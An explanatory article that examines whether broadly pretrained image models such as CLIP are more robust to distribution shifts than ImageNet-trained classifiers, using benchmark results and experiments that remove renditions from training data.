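# Does broad pretraining make AI models less brittle than narrow specialists?

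## What does it mean for a model to be brittle?

A model is brittle when it performs well on inputs that resemble its training data but much worse on inputs that differ. For example, a tumour detector can work in the hospitals that supplied its training slides but become less accurate in another hospital. For a long time, brittleness was mostly a problem for specialists, which are models trained for one task or domain. Many developers now start with broad pretraining, which means training a general model on a large and varied body of text or images, and choose particular tasks for it afterwards. Experiments are needed to find out whether this makes models less brittle.

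Whether broad pretraining makes models less brittle affects the choice between one general system for many jobs and a separate narrow system for each. A narrow system can do less, which limits the harm it can cause. If it also breaks more easily when conditions change, that weakness has to be weighed against this benefit.

An image classifier is a program that names the object in a picture. Suppose a retailer trains one on product photographs of kettles, chairs and backpacks, each on a plain background and labeled with its correct name. Training adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. The classifier does well when tested on product photographs kept out of training, but when a customer uploads a pencil sketch of a kettle, it returns "lamp".

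*Deep Hashing Network for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Venkateswara, Eusebio and colleagues, 2017) introduced Office-Home, a dataset that allows almost exactly this test. It has about 15,500 images of 65 kinds of everyday object in four styles: product pictures, ordinary photographs, clipart, and art such as sketches and paintings. When ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, is trained to name the objects using only the product pictures, it gets 60.4% of the ordinary photographs right, 38.5% of the art and 31.2% of the clipart, according to *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Structurally Regularized Deep Clustering* (2020).

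A model that scores low on sketches may be brittle, or sketches may be harder to recognise. Comparing it with a second model that learned from sketches helps separate these explanations. *Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2018) provides such a model for each style in DomainNet, its collection of about 0.6 million images of 345 kinds of object. The table gives the accuracy of one type of network, ResNet-101, after training on photographs and after training on the same style as the test images.

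| Test images | Trained on photographs | Trained on the test style |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 80.1% | 80.1% |
| Paintings | 49.4% | 66.3% |
| Clipart | 48.4% | 69.3% |
| Sketches | 38.8% | 60.7% |
| Infographics | 22.2% | 34.5% |
| Quick doodles | 6.4% | 66.8% |

The photograph-trained network's accuracy is 41 points lower on sketches than on photographs. Even a network trained on sketches reaches only 60.7% on them, so nearly half of that drop occurs because sketches are harder to recognize or because there are fewer to train on (DomainNet has about 200 sketches per object and 500 photographs). The other 22 points come from the mismatch between training and test images. The effect of the mismatch is largest for the doodles, which come from an online drawing game. Doodles are easier than sketches for networks trained on the same kind of image they are tested on, but a network trained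 on photographs recognizes almost none of them.

Statisticians call the source of a data set its distribution, meaning roughly which inputs turn up and how often. New product photographs are in-distribution for the retailer's classifier, and sketches are out-of-distribution. The difference between the two sources is a distribution shift. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten data sets with realistic shifts, describe data as a mixture of domains, such as hospitals, cameras or countries:

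P = Σ q_d · P_d

Here P_d is the distribution of inputs and labels within domain d, and q_d is that domain's share of the whole. A shift is then a change in these shares between training and use. For example, sketches may be absent from the training data but make up a tenth of the inputs in use. A model can also do badly on a domain that was in its training data. In one WILDS data set, a land-use classifier trained on satellite images from several continents scored 55.3% on the Americas and 32.8% on Africa. In these terms, broad pretraining is an attempt to leave as few domains as possible with a training share of zero.

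A classifier that recognises kettles in catalogue photographs may fail on a drawing of one. The usual explanation is that training favours any pattern that predicts the right name, even one that has little to do with the object. A steel sheen may identify kettles in a catalogue, but a pencil sketch has no sheen. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, note that many such patterns are spurious, meaning that they hold across the training set and raise the score there but fail elsewhere. They add that most studies of the problem had looked only at models trained on a single data set, ImageNet, so it was unclear how much of the failure came from the method and how much from the data.

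### ImageNet and CLIP

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that was for years the standard test of object recognition. The full collection holds over 14 million images, but in most research the name means a subset described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). That subset has 1,281,167 training photographs in 1,000 classes, plus 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for the final test. The organisers searched the web for each class name and its synonyms, in several languages, and paid online workers to check that each picture matched its class. A spot check of 1,500 test images found five errors. Some classes are much narrower than others, with 120 for breeds of dog and only one for all street signs.

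An ImageNet classifier outputs 1,000 numbers, one per class, and can't assign an image to any other class. To reuse it, a developer usually replaces the last stage and continues training on new examples. This is called fine-tuning, and the original training is then called pretraining. Venkateswara and colleagues fine-tuned a network pretrained on ImageNet to classify the household objects in Office-Home, because that dataset's 15,500 images were too few to train a deep network from scratch.

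CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learns from captions rather than from labels assigned by hand. Radford and colleagues gathered 400 million pairs of images and text from the internet. To cover a wide range of subjects, they searched for text containing any of 500,000 words and phrases, drawn largely from Wikipedia, and took at most 20,000 pairs for each.

The model has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a text encoder, which turns text into a list of the same length. It trains on batches of 32,768 pictures with their captions. For each batch, the program computes the similarity between every picture and every caption, about a billion combinations, then adjusts both encoders so that the 32,768 true pairs score higher and the false pairs lower. After enough batches, a photograph of a kettle and the words "a kettle" produce similar lists of numbers.

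That is enough to build a classifier without further training. The retailer writes out the 65 object names, puts each into a phrase such as "A photo of a kettle.", and runs the phrases through the text encoder. A new picture goes through the image encoder. If s_k is the similarity between the picture and the phrase for class k, the probability that CLIP assigns to that class is

p_k = exp(s_k / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j / τ)

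where the sum runs over all the names on the list and τ is a constant, set during training, that controls how sharply the probabilities favour the best match. The answer is the name with the highest probability. Changing the task means changing the list.

Researchers call this zero-shot use because the model does the task with no training examples for it. On ImageNet's own test, zero-shot CLIP named 76.2% of the pictures correctly, matching the original ResNet-50, which had trained on all 1.28 million ImageNet photographs. The wording of the phrases matters because a bare class name can be ambiguous (ImageNet has one "crane" class for the machine and another for the bird). Averaging over 80 different phrasings added 3.5 percentage points. "Zero-shot" refers only to the task, and the 400 million captioned pictures CLIP trained on may well include sketches of kettles.

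### Three failures under one name

People use "brittle" for at least three kinds of failure, and the retailer's classifier can suffer from all of them.

One kind of brittleness is losing accuracy on inputs that differ from the training data but weren't designed to make the model fail, such as a sketch or a product photograph from a new supplier with worse lighting. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) calls a shift natural if the test images are unmodified, and synthetic if someone has altered existing images to test the model. Researchers usually measure this kind of brittleness by average accuracy over the new images.

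Another kind of brittleness is vulnerability to adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool the model. To make one, an attacker starts with a photograph that the classifier gets right, such as one of a kettle, and calculates which small change to each pixel would push the answer towards error. The attacker makes those changes, checks that none exceeds a fixed limit, and repeats. In the tests that Taori and colleagues ran, the limit on each pixel was at most 2/255 of the brightness range, too little for a person to notice. Robustness to these attacks depends on the worst case, because a competent attacker can find a harmful alteration within the limit even if it would rarely occur by chance. ImageNet-A is a borderline case. Its makers chose ordinary photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong, but they did not alter them, and Taori and colleagues count the set among the natural shifts.

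The remaining failure is answering confidently without knowledge. Suppose a customer uploads a picture of a saxophone, which is not among the 65 objects. CLIP's formula divides a total probability of one among the names on the list, so some household object has to come out as the most probable answer. When Radford and colleagues compared CLIP with five people on photographs of 37 breeds of cat and dog, the people could answer "I don't know", but CLIP could not.

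For image models, researchers measure this failure in two ways. The first is calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The second is out-of-distribution detection, the ability to flag a picture that belongs to none of the model's classes, usually because its highest class score is low. One common test sets the score threshold so that 95% of familiar pictures pass, then counts how many unfamiliar ones also pass. In language models, which write their answers freely, the corresponding failure is confabulation, a fluent, confident and false reply to a question the model lacks the knowledge to answer.

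A model can do well on one of these and badly on another, partly because of how each is calculated. A classifier that gets 39% of sketches right and reports 39% confidence on each is perfectly calibrated but nearly useless on sketches. One that gets 80% right is far more useful, even if it is badly calibrated because it always reports 99% confidence. A classifier with high average accuracy on sketches can also still be vulnerable to adversarial examples, because the altered pictures an attacker looks for hardly ever turn up in a natural sample and so barely affect the average.

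Experiments support this. Taori and colleagues ran 204 ImageNet models through 213 test conditions and found that robustness to synthetic changes, including adversarial ones, often provided little or no robustness to natural shifts. Models trained to resist adversarial examples were a partial exception, since they also handled the small differences between neighbouring frames of a video relatively well. But they were less accurate in general, and on one of the two video tests the ResNet-50 versions scored 8.5 points lower on average than ordinary ones.

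Improving a model's robustness to one natural shift does not guarantee robustness to another. Koh and colleagues point to earlier work in which a method that improved robustness on a standard image data set consistently reduced it on satellite images. A model's confidence can also become less reliable as its accuracy improves. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) compared 84 zero-shot CLIP models with 44 fine-tuned on ImageNet. Fine-tuning raised accuracy and worsened calibration on every test set, and some of the fine-tuned models were also worse at spotting pictures from unfamiliar classes. A claim that a model is "more robust" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of failure was tested.

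### Three senses of "narrow"

"Narrow" needs the same care, because it can describe the training data, the task, or what the system can do with its answers.

Narrow training data come from few sources or in few styles, like the retailer's catalogue. Whether a dataset counts as narrow depends on what it is compared with. ImageNet is broad compared with 15,500 pictures of household objects, which is why Venkateswara and colleagues used it for pretraining, but it is narrow compared with CLIP's 400 million captioned pictures. In comparisons with CLIP, the ImageNet models are therefore the specialists.

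A narrow task allows few kinds of answer. ImageNet models have no output for "person", so to score them on video frames with that label, Taori and colleagues had to pool the outputs for three related classes: baseball player, bridegroom and scuba diver. Data and task are often both narrow, but one can be narrow without the other. CLIP does a narrow task after training on broad data when it chooses from a list of 65 names, and so does a CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet. A captioning model trained only on catalogue pages would have narrow data but a broad task, because it could write any text. A narrow task can also limit what a model learns from its data. Radford and colleagues found that CLIP's internal features were 14.7 points better than those of the best ImageNet model for telling German traffic signs apart. They suggest that ImageNet's single label for street signs may have taught its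 models to ignore the differences between them.

The surrounding system determines how narrow a model's powers to act are. The retailer could let the classifier suggest a search term, which the customer can ignore, or let it approve refunds based on an uploaded picture. The same model misclassifies the sketch equally often in both cases, but in the second case the mistake costs money. A very general model may only be able to display text, while a small specialist may control a factory's emergency stop. Benchmarks such as ImageNet and WILDS vary the data and the task and record only the answers, so their scores don't measure the consequences of a wrong answer.

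## How much more robust was CLIP than models trained only on ImageNet?

A classifier that does better on ordinary photographs usually does better on unusual ones too, so higher accuracy under a distribution shift doesn't by itself show that a classifier is more robust. *Interpreting CLIP* (Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023) reports the accuracy of networks trained on ImageNet, both on ImageNet's own test and on five shifted versions of it. A ResNet-50 scored 70% on the standard test and averaged 30% on the shifted ones. A vision transformer, a newer type of network, scored 80% and 41%. The transformer did 11 points better under shift, but both networks lost about 40 points when the pictures changed.

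A model can also score higher than another on the shifted test even though its accuracy drops more. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second scores one point higher on the shifted test, but its accuracy falls by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first.

### Effective and relative robustness

To separate robustness from general ability, Taori and colleagues estimated how well an ordinary model with the same standard accuracy would do on the shifted pictures. They plotted standard accuracy against shifted accuracy for 78 models trained only on ImageNet, without any technique for improving robustness, and the points lay close to a line. One of the shifted tests, ImageNetV2, consists of new photographs collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. On that test, standard accuracy explained practically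 all the variation in shifted accuracy (r² = 1.00). On ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes, r² was 0.95.

The line is straight only after a change of scale. The baseline, which is the shifted accuracy to expect from an ordinary model with standard accuracy x, is

β(x) = expit(w · logit(x) + b)

Here logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)), expit is its inverse, and w and b are the slope and intercept of the fitted line. The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so an improvement from 98% to 99%, which halves the errors, counts for more than one from 50% to 51%.

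Effective robustness is the accuracy a model achieves on the shifted test minus the baseline's prediction:

ρ = acc_shifted − β(acc_standard)

Crabbé and colleagues fitted such a line to the average over their five shifted sets and got w = 0.76 and b = −1.49. For the ResNet-50, logit(0.70) is 0.85, so the expression in brackets is −0.85 and its expit is 0.30. The line therefore predicts 30%, which is what the network scored, so its effective robustness is zero. The transformer scored 11 points higher, but the line predicts 39% for it, so 2 of those points are effective robustness and the other 9 come from its being a better classifier.

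A model can have positive effective robustness and still be a bad choice, because a technique might lower standard accuracy a lot and shifted accuracy a little less. Taori and colleagues therefore define a second quantity, relative robustness, which compares a model with the version of it that lacks the technique:

τ = acc_shifted(with the technique) − acc_shifted(without it)

Adversarially trained networks show why both relative and effective robustness matter. The ResNet-50 versions that did worse than ordinary ones on a video test averaged −8.5 points of relative robustness but 4.3 points of effective robustness, because their accuracy fell less than expected from their low standard scores.

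A useful technique has to raise both. Taori and colleagues tested 204 models, 86 of which used a technique meant to improve robustness, such as adversarial training, training on distorted pictures or a change to the network's design. Few of the 204 models had positive values of both, and none had large values of both.

Training on more data was the main exception, but it helped only a little and not every time. Several networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures had an effective robustness of 1.5 points on ImageNetV2, while a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million pictures had −0.2. In the best case, extra data reduced the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5. Shrinking ImageNet by a factor of up to 32 lowered accuracy but left effective robustness on ImageNetV2 unchanged, which suggests that more pictures of the same sort don't help. The gains were far larger, up to 29 points,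 on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet's objects. But Taori and colleagues warned that the extra training data may have contained renditions too.

### CLIP on the shifted tests

Radford and colleagues then tested CLIP on the same seven natural shifts. They compared their best zero-shot CLIP model with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-101 that had the same ImageNet score. The table shows their results for ImageNet and five of the shifted datasets.

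| Test set | Pictures | ResNet-101 | CLIP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | The standard test photographs | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0 |
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, collected the same way | 64.3% | 70.1% | 5.8 |
| ImageNet Sketch | Sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% | 35.0 |
| ObjectNet | Objects in a variety of scenes | 32.6% | 72.3% | 39.7 |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, sculptures and other renditions | 37.7% | 88.9% | 51.2 |
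| ImageNet-A | Photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong | 2.7% | 77.1% | 74.4 |

Because the two models have the same standard accuracy, the baseline predicts the same shifted accuracy for both. The ResNet-101 is also a typical ImageNet model. One with the same 76.2% score in Taori and colleagues' collection had an effective robustness on ImageNetV2 of less than a tenth of a point. Its score can therefore stand in for the baseline. On ObjectNet, that gives CLIP an effective robustness of

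ρ ≈ 72.3 − 32.6 = 39.7 points

This is many times the gain that any earlier technique produced on ordinary photographs. The figure is approximate, partly because only 113 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes appear in ObjectNet, and two models with equal accuracy across all 1,000 may differ on those 113. CLIP also gained 2.3 points of accuracy from using ObjectNet's own object names instead of ImageNet's, a switch that a fixed ImageNet classifier can't make. Without the switch, the gap would be about 37 points.

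The largest difference in the table, on ImageNet-A, is the least informative. The dataset's makers used a ResNet-50 to pick the photographs, so a similar network was bound to do badly. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than a ResNet-50 scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, while above that level each extra point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. A good part of CLIP's 74-point lead therefore reflects how the photographs were chosen. ImageNet-R covers only 200 classes, which leaves fewer wrong answers to choose from, so CLIP's 88.9% there doesn't show that it classifies paintings more easily than photographs.

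Of the test sets, ImageNetV2 has the photographs most similar to ImageNet's. The ResNet-101's accuracy falls 11.9 points there, and CLIP's falls 6.1, about half as much. People do about equally well on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, so greater difficulty doesn't explain these drops.

Radford and colleagues reported that zero-shot CLIP models shrink the robustness gap by up to 75%. The gap is the difference between accuracy on ImageNet and average accuracy over the seven shifted sets, with ImageNet limited to the classes that each set covers. The 75% figure is the best result among several CLIP models of different sizes. The ResNet-101 makes five times as many mistakes on the shifted sets as on ImageNet.

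The best CLIP model is also larger than a ResNet-101 and has a different architecture, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the network from the effect of its training. Crabbé and colleagues compared networks with the same architecture but different training. The last two columns of this table are derived from their fitted line.

| Network | Training | ImageNet | Five shifted sets | Baseline | Effective robustness |
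|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 70% | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| ResNet-50 | CLIP, OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 60% | 44% | 23% | 21 |
| ResNet-50 | CLIP, 15 million pairs | 32% | 18% | 11% | 7 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | ImageNet labels | 80% | 41% | 39% | 2 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | CLIP, OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 68% | 60% | 29% | 31 |

CLIP is still more robust when both models use the same network, and this result doesn't depend on the logit formula. The CLIP transformer keeps 88% of its ImageNet accuracy on the shifted sets, compared with 51% for the ImageNet-trained one.

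However, the ResNet-50 trained on only 15 million pairs has positive effective robustness but is still 12 points less accurate on the shifted pictures than the ImageNet-trained network. Its accuracy drops less mainly because it was lower on the original pictures. Web training improved both effective robustness and accuracy on the shifted pictures only when there was a great deal of it.

CLIP's advantage also depends on what is unusual about a picture. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (2024) measured effective robustness separately for ten visual factors. CLIP models generally did better than other ImageNet models on six, including colour, texture, shape and size, but worse when an object was in an unusual pose or only partly in view.

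Evidence on misleading cues is mixed too. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) sorted pictures by the strength of their spurious cues and compared 89 models. Zero-shot CLIP models did much better on the pictures with the weakest cues than their scores on the pictures with the strongest cues would predict. But CLIP still depends partly on the background. According to *SwordBench* (2026), its accuracy on CounterAnimal, a data set of 45 kinds of animal, drops significantly when the animals appear in uncommon surroundings rather than common ones. Outside the ImageNet family of tests, *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) found that broadly pretrained models did well on data sets with controlled shifts but were often of limited help on real-world ones, where several shifts can occur at once unnoticed.

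### Changing the reference test

All these figures use ImageNet as the standard test, which may not be fair to both sides. When OpenAI announced the model in *CLIP*, it compared ImageNet classifiers to a student who passes an exam by studying only past papers. CLIP had not trained on ImageNet, so OpenAI considered its ImageNet score a better guide to its performance elsewhere. But if training on ImageNet raises a model's ImageNet score more than its general ability, it also raises the baseline's prediction for that model. A model trained on other data gets a lower prediction, which is easier to beat.

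Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, checked how much this matters by changing the reference test. They trained one group of models on ImageNet and another on YFCC-15M, a collection of 15 million captioned web photographs, and used ImageNetV2 as the shifted test for both. They built a second reference test from YFCC pictures kept out of training. They labelled these pictures automatically and kept those whose tags matched exactly one ImageNet class, which left 22,550 pictures in 451 classes.

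The YFCC models looked more robust when ImageNet was the reference, because they did better on ImageNetV2 than ImageNet models with the same ImageNet score. When the same models were compared on the same shifted pictures with the YFCC test as the reference, the ImageNet models mostly looked more robust. In both comparisons, the group that had not trained on the reference data looked more robust.

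The same thing happens when ImageNet is the broader of two data sets. Shi and colleagues compared ImageNet models with models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes. When they predicted accuracy on a shifted version of CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-10 accuracy alone, the ImageNet models had an effective robustness of 3.9 points. That fell to 0.6 points when they also used ImageNet accuracy in the prediction.

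Their remedy is to use both references at once. If x is a model's accuracy on one reference test and y its accuracy on the other, the baseline becomes

β(x, y) = expit(w_x · logit(x) + w_y · logit(y) + b)

and effective robustness is again the shifted accuracy minus this prediction. The formula describes a plane where the old one described a line. To fit it, Shi and colleagues used ImageNet models, web-trained models and models trained on mixtures of the two sources. They did this once for YFCC and once for LAION, another collection of web pictures with captions, from which they sampled 15 million pairs.

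The table gives average effective robustness, in percentage points, over four shifted sets: ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet Sketch and ObjectNet. Each baseline is a fit to all the models together, so the ImageNet models fall below zero in the first column of numbers.

| Models | ImageNet as the only reference | Both references |
|---|---|---|
| *Comparison with YFCC* | | |
| Trained on ImageNet | −1.57 | 0.07 |
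| Trained on YFCC | 2.59 | 0.77 |
| Downloaded CLIP models, trained on YFCC | 5.98 | 1.26 |
| *Comparison with LAION* | | |
| Trained on ImageNet | −5.05 | −0.02 |
| Trained on LAION | 5.96 | 0.00 |
| Downloaded CLIP models, trained on LAION | 22.59 | 1.30 |

The YFCC models' lead over the ImageNet models shrinks from 4.2 points to 0.7, and the LAION models' lead shrinks from 11 points to almost nothing. The downloaded models come from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, and were not used to fit the baselines. Those in the last row were trained on 400 million pairs, as many as OpenAI's CLIP, and their lead shrinks from 22.6 points to 1.3.

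This average hides some differences between the tests. On sketches, the LAION-trained OpenCLIP models fall from 38.9 points above the baseline to 1.3 below it. On ImageNet-R, they fall from 39.8 points above it to 7.5, so they keep some advantage on paintings and other renditions even with both references.

The plane also predicts much better than the line. For sketches, ImageNet accuracy alone explained 28% of the variation among the ImageNet, LAION and mixed models, while ImageNet and LAION accuracy together explained 94%.

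This is strong evidence that the headline figures depend on the choice of reference, but it doesn't show how robust OpenAI's own CLIP is. The two-reference method needs a test drawn from each model's training data. OpenAI never released its 400 million pairs, so nobody can recalculate the 40 points on ObjectNet this way. Shi and colleagues also assume that the two reference tests resemble each other more than either resembles the shifted pictures. They point out that sketches may not be out-of-distribution for a model trained on the web.

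A result near zero can also hide a real advantage from web training. Web-trained models do relatively well on the web test, so a model's two reference scores are a good clue to where its training data came from. If web training really does help on sketches, a formula that includes the web score can count that advantage as expected. This is less of a worry because the same plane also has to fit the 56 models trained on mixtures of ImageNet and LAION. But a near-zero result means only that a model does as well on the shifted pictures as its two scores predict, and the model can still do much better on them than an ImageNet model.

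### What "robust" should mean here

The disagreement comes from two meanings of robustness, which coincide when all the models have the same training data. The first is how well a model applies what it has learned to data unlike its training data. Shi and colleagues' method measures this by giving each model a reference test drawn from its own training source, and in this sense web-trained models are about as robust as ImageNet models. The second is how well a model's accuracy holds up when inputs move away from a fixed standard, regardless of what the model trained on. CLIP is far more robust than ImageNet models in this second sense.

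Crabbé and colleagues accepted that none of the models stands out when YFCC is used as a second reference alongside ImageNet. They still confined their analysis to shifts away from ImageNet, where most zero-shot CLIP models are clearly more robust than supervised ones. That choice is reasonable for studying what distinguishes the two groups, but it leaves open whether CLIP performs better on pictures that are new to it.

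A model is brittle if it does poorly on inputs unlike its own training data. The ImageNet comparisons show that the ImageNet models are brittle, but they are weaker evidence that CLIP is not. CLIP might score well on sketches because it generalises well or because its training data included sketches, and we can't tell which from effective robustness alone.

A user may not care whether a model was trained on sketches. The retailer from the earlier example only needs a classifier that recognises a sketched kettle, so the useful measure is raw accuracy, weighted by how often each kind of picture is uploaded. If one upload in ten is a sketch and the rest resemble ImageNet photographs, then by the scores Radford and colleagues report, the ResNet-101 would get 71.1% of all uploads right and CLIP 74.6%, which reduces CLIP's 35-point lead on sketches to 3.5 points overall.

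The raw numbers don't always favour the general model. In Crabbé and colleagues' comparison of identical transformers, the ImageNet-trained one is 12 points better on standard photographs and the CLIP one is 19 points better on shifted pictures. If s is the share of shifted pictures among the inputs, the two are equally accurate when

80 − 39s = 68 − 8s

which gives s = 0.39. The CLIP version is the more accurate choice only if more than about 39% of the inputs are unusual. For the two ResNet-50 networks in the same comparison, the figure is 42%. Someone whose pictures nearly all look like ImageNet's would get more right answers from the specialist, even though it is much less robust by the usual measure. The calculation changes if errors on unusual pictures cost more than other errors, or if the user can't tell in advance how common such pictures will be.

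## Do broad models generalise, or have they seen more?

Broad pretraining could have produced CLIP's 35-point lead on sketches through transfer or exposure. With transfer, a model learns enough about a kettle's shape from photographs, paintings and cartoons to recognise a pencil sketch of one, even if it never trained on a sketch. With exposure, it recognises the sketch because its web training pictures already included plenty of sketched kettles.

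The difference between generalising and having seen more matters when a model is given a kind of input that its training data lacked, because exposure can't help there. To look for evidence of generalisation, several groups have retrained CLIP from scratch on image datasets whose contents they controlled.

### What made CLIP robust

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways that could explain its robustness. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) examined five possible causes: the number of training pictures, the mix of pictures, the captions used in training, the phrases used at test time, and the contrastive loss, which trains CLIP to match pictures with captions. The number of training pictures was the easiest to dismiss, because shrinking ImageNet had left effective robustness unchanged.

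Testing the captions took more work because ImageNet's photographs have labels but no captions. Many of the photographs came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and Fang and colleagues recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of them. For 94% of these, the text contained the name of the ImageNet class. They could then train two ResNet-50 encoders on the same photographs, one using this text as captions, as CLIP does, and the other using ordinary labels.

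The caption-trained models had roughly the same accuracy under shift as other ImageNet models with similar ImageNet scores, so captions alone did not add robustness. The best of them scored 31.5% on ImageNet and averaged 10% on five shifted test sets. Crabbé and colleagues' comparison included a ResNet-50 CLIP that differed mainly in its training images, which came from 15 million image-text pairs from the web. It had almost the same ImageNet score, 32%, but averaged 18% under shift.

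Fang and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, by taking the language out of web training. They searched the captions in YFCC-15M for the names of ImageNet classes, used any match as an ordinary label, and trained a network on the pictures with these labels instead of the captions. The resulting classifier had no language model but was about as accurate as CLIP. The test-time phrases and the contrastive loss also contributed little or nothing to robustness, which left the mix of training pictures as the main cause. Captions matter indirectly, because developers who can use them don't have to pay people to label millions of varied pictures.

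In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP models separately on six collections: YFCC from Flickr, LAION and Conceptual Captions from web pages in general, RedCaps from Reddit, WIT from Wikipedia, and a set of stock images from Shutterstock. No collection was best on every test. Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, and RedCaps gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. On ImageNetV2, the choice of source made almost no difference.

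Nguyen and colleagues found that combining two collections didn't beat using the better one alone, which suggests that variety in itself doesn't make models robust. Models trained on 7.5 million pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION had a robustness between that of models trained on 15 million pairs from either source alone, and so did models trained on all 30 million pairs. As the share of LAION pictures rose, the models' robustness moved smoothly from YFCC's level to LAION's.

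Mixing sources therefore dilutes the best one for any particular test. It also protects a developer from having picked the worst one, which has some value when nobody knows what shift to expect. But the smooth change is hard to reconcile with the idea that varied data teach a model a general skill for handling novelty. Each collection seems instead to help to the extent that its pictures suit the test, as we would expect if broad models do better because they have seen more.

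### Removing the sketches

A direct way to test whether a model relies on having seen similar pictures is to delete those pictures from its training data and train again. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, began by using the internal features of an existing CLIP model to measure how similar each test picture was to its nearest neighbour in LAION. CLIP was more accurate on pictures with closer neighbours, getting about 35% of the most unfamiliar sketches right and up to 69% of those with a duplicate in the training data.

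They then cut LAION down until it was no more similar to the test sketches than ImageNet is. For each sketch, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION picture that was more similar to the sketch than that. This rule is much stricter than deleting near-duplicates, which exist for only 3.1% of the sketches. It removed 8.3 million of about 201 million pictures.

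When Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained CLIP with some pictures deleted from its data, its accuracy on ImageNet Sketch fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ordinary ImageNet-trained model with the same score on photographs would get about 14%, so the deleted pictures accounted for only 5 points of CLIP's 36-point lead. The researchers concluded that CLIP draws on the scale and diversity of its data to learn more general features.

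They pointed out a gap in their method. If a test picture is a sketch of a dog, the rule deletes the sketches of dogs that resemble it most but keeps sketches of cats, bicycles and kettles. Deleting those too requires a way to recognise a sketch whatever it depicts.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) studied domain contamination in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. Domain contamination occurs when the training data contain the same kind of material that a test treats as new. They labelled 19,000 random LAION pictures by hand as "natural" (photographs and other pictures with fine texture), "rendition" (sketches, paintings and graphics with flat or simplified texture) or "ambiguous" (the rest). They then trained classifiers on these labels to sort the whole collection, and set the thresholds so that about 98% of the pictures assigned to each class belonged there.

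At least 7.9% of the LAION pictures, or about 16 million, were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's. Renditions also made up at least 6.4% of the pruned collection from the 2023 experiment. ImageNet-R and several DomainNet test sets contained pictures of the wrong kind, so the group cleaned those too.

The group then trained the same CLIP network on several collections of 57 million pictures. The table shows average accuracy on the cleaned tests, five of photographs and seven of renditions.

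| Training pictures (57 million in each case) | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pictures only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural pictures, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Natural pictures, with 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions when they were removed from its training data. On cleaned photograph tests, it did slightly better than the model trained on the random sample, and on the original, uncleaned tests it did slightly worse (36.9% against 37.6%). So the filtering had not simply produced a bad training set.

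The strict sorting also removed all the ambiguous pictures, such as collages and pages of text, and their absence might have caused the loss. That is unlikely, because adding 13 million renditions and no ambiguous pictures brought accuracy back to 40.8% (second row of the table). The ratio between the first and last rows stayed much the same when the group repeated the comparison with collections of 4 to 45 million pictures. The group expects the ratio to hold for larger collections, although OpenAI's was seven times the size of the largest they tried.

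On the shifted test sets made up of photographs (ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet), the model trained only on natural pictures had about the same effective robustness as models trained on ordinary LAION data. CLIP's lead on photographs of objects in odd positions therefore doesn't depend on having seen drawings, and the result doesn't show that CLIP's robustness is an illusion. The lead may still come partly from having seen similar photographs, because the 57 million natural pictures surely included many snapshots of cluttered rooms, and the experiment didn't remove them.

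### Splitting the benefit

Removing all renditions from the training data removes sketches, along with the paintings and clipart from which a model might have generalised to sketches. The 22 points that CLIP lost therefore combine the effect of not seeing sketches with the effect of not seeing related styles. Separating the two requires a model trained on many styles but no sketches.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, trained such models, varying only the training data. They started from ImageNet-Captions and added DomainNet pictures in chosen styles, with simple captions such as "a sketch of a dog", while keeping the total number of pictures about the same. They divided DomainNet's objects into two groups and always tested on sketches of the second group, with every DomainNet object as a possible answer.

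| Training pictures | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| Mostly photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs, clipart, paintings, infographics and doodles | 30.1% |
| The same styles, plus sketches of the first group of objects | 28.1% |
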